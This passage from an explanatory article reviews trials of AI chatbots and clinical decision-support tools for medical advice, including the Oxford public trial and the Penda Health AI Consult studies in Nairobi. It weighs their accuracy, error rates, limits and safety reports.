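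Some participants used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Command R+, a model from the company Cohere. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* adds the result for people who used a search engine:

| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
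|---|---|---|
| models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| people using their normal sources | over 40% (search engines) | chatbot users did no better |

Most of the coverage was about the fall from 95% to 35% in naming the illness, but the figures for choosing the right action matter more for safety. A person with a bleed on the brain needs to call an ambulance, whether or not they can name the condition. The models chose the wrong action in about 44% of cases when tested alone, and the failure rate rose to about 56% when people used them. So the conversation explains nearly all of the failure to name the illness, but much of the failure to choose the right action occurred even without it.

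For someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine, the relevant gap is between roughly 35% and 40%, in favour of the search engine. This is much smaller than the gap in the headlines, but Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News that it was statistically meaningful.

Like the İzmir test, the trial used only ten cases, and a large number of participants doesn't make up for that. The participants also weren't ill, as Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. People with real symptoms might do better, since they can check where it hurts when a chatbot asks, or worse, since they may be frightened or in pain.

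### Where the conversations broke down

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back (Nature Asia, 2026). According to the Times article, user error caused about half of the mistakes. If that estimate comes from the same 30 conversations, the true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

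One participant given the gallstones scenario told a chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and it suggested indigestion. The participant had left out details about where the pain was and how often it came, which would probably have led the model to suggest gallstones.

Two others described symptoms of the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o. One reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other also reported a stiff neck and pain in the light, but said the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room.

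"Very, very small words make very big differences", Bean told the newspaper. That is only partly fair, because a sudden start is a classic sign of this kind of bleed and the first participant hadn't mentioned it, though a doctor would have asked. The first reply was still bad, because a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was in GPT-4o's other reply.

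University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that chatbot replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, and that users struggled to tell them apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. A test graded by doctors can't detect this problem, because doctors can easily recognise the right suggestion in a list of five.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

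OpenAI responded to the trial by saying it had since retired the model. A spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean also wants chatbots to ask more questions, and doesn't think users should have to work out the perfect question.

Google has tested this idea on people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their symptoms to Gemini 2.0 Flash between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two worked through the questions that medical students learn, such as when the symptom started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

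A version counted as right if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a health professional. The versions that used a doctor's standard list of questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, accuracy was 27.6% higher in the four versions that interviewed the user than in the one that didn't, so asking questions apparently helped even without a doctor's list.

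Breda and colleagues also gave doctors the same conversations to read, and the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses were less accurate than the model's. This result is limited, since the doctors couldn't ask questions or examine anyone. Including the right illness in a list of five is also easier than reaching a conclusion and choosing an action, as the Oxford participants had to do. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 people reported a diagnosis from a professional, so the accuracy figures leave out the rest, some of whom probably had nothing seriously wrong.

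A second Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the chatbot could help with a more modest task, preparing people for a doctor's appointment. Everyone used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but some got a version that followed a set plan. It asked about the visit and the person's health, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. The control group got a version with only minimal instructions.

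| | Planned version | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| user felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| user felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| clinicians rated the preparation as comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |

The clinicians, who didn't know about the study's design, rated the safety of both versions highly. Users' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. A person can feel well prepared after a conversation with little substance, so satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for checking the advice.

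The study also lost most of its participants. Of the 5,960 people who joined, 1,656 started a conversation, and the main analysis included 802. The surveys cover 460 conversations, only 79 of them from the control group. Follow-up answers two weeks later covered only 95 conversations, far too few to show whether the visits themselves went better.

The two Google studies are good evidence that a chatbot that asks questions beats one that doesn't, but neither had a group without AI, so they can't show that it beats a search engine. The Oxford trial's result on that comparison was unfavourable, but its models asked far fewer questions. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a Chinese trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to use either the model DeepSeek or a search engine, and compared the participants' answers with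 their own first guesses and with doctors' decisions. The trial had 6,360 participants, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration*, almost five times as many as the Oxford trial. It ended in July 2025, so its DeepSeek model is also old by now.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

The largest body of evidence from real care is about a tool for clinicians. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the work of clinical officers at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. These officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the clinics' patients.

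The tool runs in the background. Whenever an officer finishes part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to the model. The officer then sees a green mark if there is no concern, a yellow one with optional advice, or a red alert. They have to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they still make every decision.

From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinical officers in 15 clinics. The paper's main figure is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool.

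Korom and colleagues report how much the tool reduced errors in relative terms, and how many visits it took to avoid one error. Together, those figures imply roughly these error rates:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

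The physicians found a meaningful treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. The exact rates are uncertain because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29). This disagreement affects both groups alike, so the difference between them is more reliable than either rate.

The tool did much less in its first month, when treatment errors fell by about 4%, a change that could have been due to chance. Officers were leaving many red alerts unresolved. Penda then fixed technical problems, had respected colleagues coach the officers, and showed each officer how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. A clinic that only installed the software might see little of the benefit.

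OpenAI paid for the study, and its employees helped write the paper and chose the physicians on the panel. Blinding the raters guarded against some of the resulting bias, but a more independently led trial was still desirable.

### Did the patients do better?

Fewer errors should make patients healthier, but this is hard to show. When Penda phoned patients eight days after a visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

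Patients' behaviour is also a misleading measure of the quality of care. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that people who leave with medicine feel looked after, whether or not they needed the medicine.

A randomised trial in the same network followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in the summer of 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Several Penda employees co-wrote the paper, but researchers from Kenyan and British institutes led the work. The team enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers and asked experts to judge whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

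It had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The raw failure rate was higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. One clinic, for example, saw 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

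Experts reviewed 2,000 of the officers' records and were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group. The assistant cost about four US cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, and Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback. The result therefore isn't necessarily a failure, though better notes are of little use to a patient who recovers no faster. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, and estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

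### Why a clinician gets more out of the same model

The Oxford trial and the Nairobi clinics both used GPT-4o, although OpenAI updated it in between. It didn't help the British public, but it improved the decisions of clinical officers in Nairobi. Much of the difference comes from the work the officers did before and after the model processed the case.

A clinical officer has already asked about the symptoms, examined the patient and taken their temperature. If the vital signs are missing from the record, AI Consult raises a red alert. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term *preformulation gap* for the difference between what patients tell a model and the information it needs. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, and the paper cites a classic 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the referral letter and the history were enough for the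 doctor to reach the diagnosis that was later accepted.

A trained clinician also has a decent chance of noticing bad advice, while a patient at home usually doesn't. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of the model's outputs to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But clinicians can reject good advice too. The trial's officers completely ignored the advice in 23% of the reviewed cases, and the experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

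A missed problem can also do more harm when a patient uses a chatbot at home, because the patient may decide not to see anyone. If AI Consult misses a problem, the patient still gets the care that the officer would have given without it.

Professionals also ask AI different questions. Turktime's *Çarpıcı araştırma* summarises a study in the medical journal JAMA of how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and advanced practice nurses used OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and patient management, and 14% concerned diagnosis. These users typically know or have a good idea what the patient has and want to know what to do about it, so their queries can't be used to judge how well a chatbot serves someone who starts with a symptom such as stomach pain.

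### How many people ask

A quarter of American adults use AI tools for health advice, according to national polling that Tan and colleagues cite, and about six in ten of those use them to research a condition before seeing a doctor. People ask ChatGPT more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News. That count must have originated with OpenAI, since nobody else can see all the conversations. None of these figures is specific to Türkiye, where patients' habits and the cost of seeing a doctor are different.

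Breda and colleagues cite Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2026), who found that close to 20% of health-related chats involved assessing symptoms or discussing a condition. If the same share held for ChatGPT, it would receive about eight million such questions a day. A dangerous fault that appeared in one in 10,000 of them would then affect about 800 people daily, and researchers would never hear about most of those cases.

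### Individual cases

Chatbots have so many users that they will have seriously harmed some people and saved others. A well-documented case, like a single bad answer in a small test, proves that something can happen but not how often it does. The cases that become public aren't a fair sample either, because a poisoning is more likely to make the news than a patient who went to hospital in time and recovered.

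Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer at a Penda clinic, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She says she would have missed it on any other day and the child would have gone home. She may well be right, but she can't know for certain what she would have done without the tool.

The safety reports from the 2025 Penda study include two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer without access to AI Consult. The software was running in the background for comparison and had raised several red alerts that the officer couldn't see. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died although AI Consult had recommended oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when alerts didn't always appear properly, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

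Korom and colleagues judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths, and found no case in which its advice had caused harm. But the study had only 12 safety reports, and staff can only report harm they hear about. The randomised trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. Both findings concern a tool that advised clinicians, so neither offers much reassurance about patients who use a chatbot alone.

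ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, put the use of AI chatbots in healthcare at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. According to Science News, its report describes chatbots that suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. The ranking is a judgement about possible harm, made without a reliable count of actual harm.

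### What doctors and developers advise

Rebecca Payne, the family doctor who led the medical side of the Oxford trial, warns patients that asking a language model about their symptoms can be dangerous because it may give a wrong diagnosis or miss an emergency. Scott Lucas of ECRI is slightly less strict, saying it is unsafe to rely solely on a chatbot's output. Lucas's advice is easier to follow for the millions of people who already use chatbots. It also fits the evidence better, since chatbots seem useful for preparing questions for a doctor.

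The developers' own studies point to a similar role, though not consistently. Google told the control chatbot in its visit-preparation study not to give medical advice, diagnoses or treatment recommendations, but in the Fitbit study it had its chatbots offer people a list of possible diagnoses. OpenAI's defence of its products relies on follow-up questions, which help only if people answer them. It helps to mention how suddenly a new headache began even if the chatbot doesn't ask, but most patients don't know that this matters.

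Privacy is another risk. In the Istanbul Medical Chamber's magazine, Karan tells doctors to anonymise patient data irreversibly before entering it into a system such as Gemini, and to check how the company processes and stores what they upload. This is one author's guidance for doctors, not an official rule for patients, but patients can likewise cover their name and identity number before photographing a laboratory report for a chatbot.
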